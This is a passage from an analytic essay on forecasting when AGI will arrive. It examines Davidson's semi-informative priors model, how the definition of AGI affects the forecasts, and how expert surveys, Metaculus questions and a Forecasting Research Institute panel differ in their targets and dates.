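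The formula shows how much the forecast depends on that guess. If people reach one in four such goals within a century, $N$ is about 300 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2 per cent. The chance rises to 8.9 per cent if they reach half, and falls to 1.6 per cent if they reach one in ten. Two studies that Davidson proposes would be more useful than further work on the formula. He suggests that someone compile a list of goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI, and count how many researchers achieved. He also wants to test the method on what people in 1920 expected from the twentieth century.

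### Whether AGI belongs in that class

The full name of the class is "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build". *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. AGI meets both conditions, but neither requires the field to be able to state what it is trying to build.

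The list of successes is good evidence that research produces enormous changes over several decades. It is much weaker evidence that researchers reach goals they announced beforehand, because most of its endpoints weren't anybody's goal at the start. The maker of an inefficient solar panel in 1881 wasn't aiming to supply 2.6 per cent of the world's electricity by 2017, and the builders of the first general-purpose computer in 1945 weren't trying to get three billion people onto the internet. The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a team building what it had set out to build, and it took much less time than most of the others. One of the supplement's reasons for lowering the estimate is that explicit goals may succeed less often than flexible exploration.

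An unclear goal could raise or lower the probability. Builders who can't tell whether a partial design is progress will presumably waste more effort, which is a reason to start with a lower prior than for flight, where the Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel. But it is also easier to claim success when the goal is unclear. In a discussion under *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, one commenter argues that "AI" is simply "whatever works", not a specific thing that anyone chose in advance. On that view the field has many ways to succeed, but the forecast is then about what people will agree to call AGI.

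Vagueness also affects the data, because the formula uses a count of failed years and that count depends on the definition of AGI. Two people could agree on every other input, and on everything current systems can do, and still count differently. Chen and colleagues, who think AGI has already arrived, would record a success. Anyone who requires full marks in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains would record about 70 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that gives a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI over the ten years to 2036.

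Davidson says one weakness of his method is that it is insensitive to small changes in the definition. He would use different reference classes, or weight them differently, to forecast a chess grandmaster program or superintelligence, but he says his judgements may be too rough to reflect subtler changes. A forecaster in 1956 who didn't adjust for the target, and used a first-trial probability of 1/300 for chess, would have given a computer chess champion a 12 per cent chance by 1997, the same as for AGI.

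Reviewers of the study proposed other classes, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead, and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last of these. Davidson replies to the general worry about crazy events that they would get different inputs. Alchemists started much earlier, few researchers now work on their problem, and nothing proves that their goal is possible in the way the human brain does for general intelligence. This seems a good reason not to class AGI with alchemy, but it concerns whether AGI is possible and doesn't make the goal any clearer.

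The case for keeping AGI in the first class is that the model needs only a yes-or-no verdict from the definition each year and makes no use of partial progress. For many purposes, "virtually any cognitive task" is clear enough to give that verdict. A program that can't learn from one day to the next fails, and a program that does every desk job better and more cheaply than the best professionals passes. The hard cases are in between, and a machine could remain one of them for years.

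Davidson says the method is less useful for goals where people can measure progress, such as increasing the number of transistors on a chip. They can extrapolate the trend instead. So the method is most useful when a goal lacks one of the marks of an engineering target, a way to tell whether a partial design is progress. AGI probably belongs in the class as he defines it. But the class mixes goals that people could test with goals they couldn't, and nobody has worked out whether the two kinds have different success rates.

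### Degrees of AGI, first trials and light bulbs

The harshest commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* calls the model useless. The commenter accepts yearly trials as a rough picture, apart from quibbles over whether some outcome is really AGI or only has "some degree of AGI-ness", but mainly objects that a constant chance of success makes no sense and that no clear-cut event counts as the "first trial".

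The critic uses the light bulb as an example. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without making one. By the early 19th century people were making short-lived electric lights, and by late in the century success was close to inevitable. Another commenter responds that Edison tried thousands of filament materials, each with about the same chance of working. The critic replies that Edison's search was only the short final part of a much longer effort.

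The critic seems right about the history, but a forecaster who doesn't know whether the breakthrough will come after 50 years of work or 500 has to spread the probability over all those years, even if the true chance jumps suddenly from nearly zero to nearly one. Davidson similarly argues that the assumption of trials needn't be literally true, because what matters is the resulting spread of probability over the total time needed. He doubts that another reasonable spread would change the answer by more than a factor of two.

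A forecaster can set the first-trial probability by estimating the chance of success in the first 50 or 100 years and working backwards to $N$. This makes it easier to defend, because nobody has to judge how likely a research team in 1956 was to succeed by the end of the year. If the trial is then changed from a year to a month, the first-trial probability adjusts and the forecast stays about the same. The start date is still arbitrary, but it makes little difference when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

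Davidson also tries a version in which AGI needs several independent parts, which makes early success much less likely. Suppose there are two parts and we keep the overall chance within 100 years at 25 per cent. Each part then needs a 50 per cent chance within 100 years, or a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The chance of finishing both in the first year is only 1 in 10,000. The chance of having both is $(64/163)^2$, or 15.4 per cent, after 64 years and $(80/179)^2$, or 20.0 per cent, after 80. If they weren't both finished by 2020, the chance by 2036 is therefore

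$$\frac{0.200-0.154}{1-0.154}\approx 5.4\%.$$

That is slightly higher than the 4.2 per cent for a single part, because probability has moved from the early years to later ones. With 100 parts it's 6.9 per cent.

This works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are left. If we knew that three independent parts had all remained unsolved since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule would give only a 0.8 per cent chance of solving all three by 2036. This is probably the best way to get a low forecast from Kelly's or Hanson's picture of intelligence as a collection of separate tools. But it assumes the parts are independent, and language models' scores on different benchmarks have mostly risen together.

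None of these versions allows for degrees of AGI, because each treats the parts and the whole as either finished or not. A forecaster could give a separate probability for each of several definitions, but averaging them would be a mistake. If someone gives AGI 12.4 per cent under an easy definition and 1.5 per cent under a hard one, the average of about 7 per cent isn't the probability of any event. Averaging is correct when the forecaster is unsure whether a single, agreed target is easy or hard.

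### Allowing for impossibility

People who doubt that AGI is achievable at all can put that doubt into the model. Davidson gives a prior probability of 20 per cent to AGI being impossible, then updates it by Bayes' rule. Take a first-trial probability of 1/100. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 99/163, or 61 per cent. If it's impossible, failure is certain. The probability that it's impossible therefore rises to

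$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.61}\approx 29\%,$$

and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.9 per cent to 71 per cent of that, or 6.3 per cent.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, if AGI is certainly possible | By 2036, with a 20% prior that it is impossible | Probability in 2020 that it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
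| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |

The forecaster who started at 1/10 ends up with a lower forecast than the one who started at 1/100. If AGI were as easy as 1/10 implies, somebody should have built it by 2020, so the failures make it look impossible. For the first-trial probabilities he favours, allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible changes the forecast little. A sceptic would need to give that chance a much larger prior to bring the forecast close to zero.

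This doesn't answer the objection that AGI is ill-defined. Everyone can agree each year that nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine, because that target is clear even though it's impossible, but when a target is unclear, people may disagree about whether someone has already built it.

### Two questions that should have had nearly the same answer

Surveys of experts show how much the wording of a target can matter. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", defined as the point when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption.

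| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers expect it decades later. Full automation is, if anything, the easier target, so greater difficulty can't explain its later date.

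Part of the explanation may be the order of the questions. The survey first asked the second group about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had them name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. The format of the question also matters. For the same target, researchers tended to give earlier dates when AI Impacts asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent than when it gave them a year and asked for the chance.

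These results suggest that many respondents didn't have a settled idea of what they were forecasting. They don't prove that the concept is incoherent, because people also give inconsistent answers about clear events when questions emphasize different details. But a gap of 69 years is far larger than the difference between most optimists and pessimists about AI, so it's unwise to quote either date without the question respondents were asked.

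### Two lists of tests and a panel

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, avoids some of this trouble by listing tests that a system must pass. It has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the first general AI system. Both require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on the tests. A large collection of specialised programs could count as AGI under Davidson's definition but wouldn't meet the criteria for either question.

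| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam | At least 75% in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90% on average |
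| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The four-year gap here is mostly because the second target is harder. Its Turing test is longer and more adversarial, and building the car takes robotic hands. The second list doesn't fully include the first, since a system could build the car and still fail at the Atari game, but few people would call the second list easier.

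A model that solves research-level mathematics should have no trouble with a school exam, so the 2028 forecast for weakly general AI presumably reflects doubts about the other tests, or about whether anyone will run them all on one system. The lists come much closer to the precision of the Army's specification than "every task" does, which makes it easier to settle whether a machine has met them. But a machine could pass every test and still be unable to do most people's jobs, which is closer to what many people want to know about.

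In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it relied on the panel's judgement instead of specifying tests. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

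Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which makes them easy to misread. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. The chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until after 2050.

The institute's date is about 18 years later than the one for Metaculus's harder question. Much of that gap could come from the target, because outperforming top professionals in every desk job is much harder than passing four kinds of test. But different people answered the two questions, the institute's question leaves out physical work while Metaculus's includes assembling a model car, and a panel might take years to agree about a machine that already exists. The two dates alone don't show how much each of these contributes.

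High-level machine intelligence, the target in the 2023 survey, covers physical tasks as well as mental ones, so it should be harder to reach than the target given to the institute's panel. But the survey's date is 2047, slightly earlier than the panel's 2050. Giving the same forecasters both definitions, in random order, would show whether they ever predict an earlier date for the harder one.
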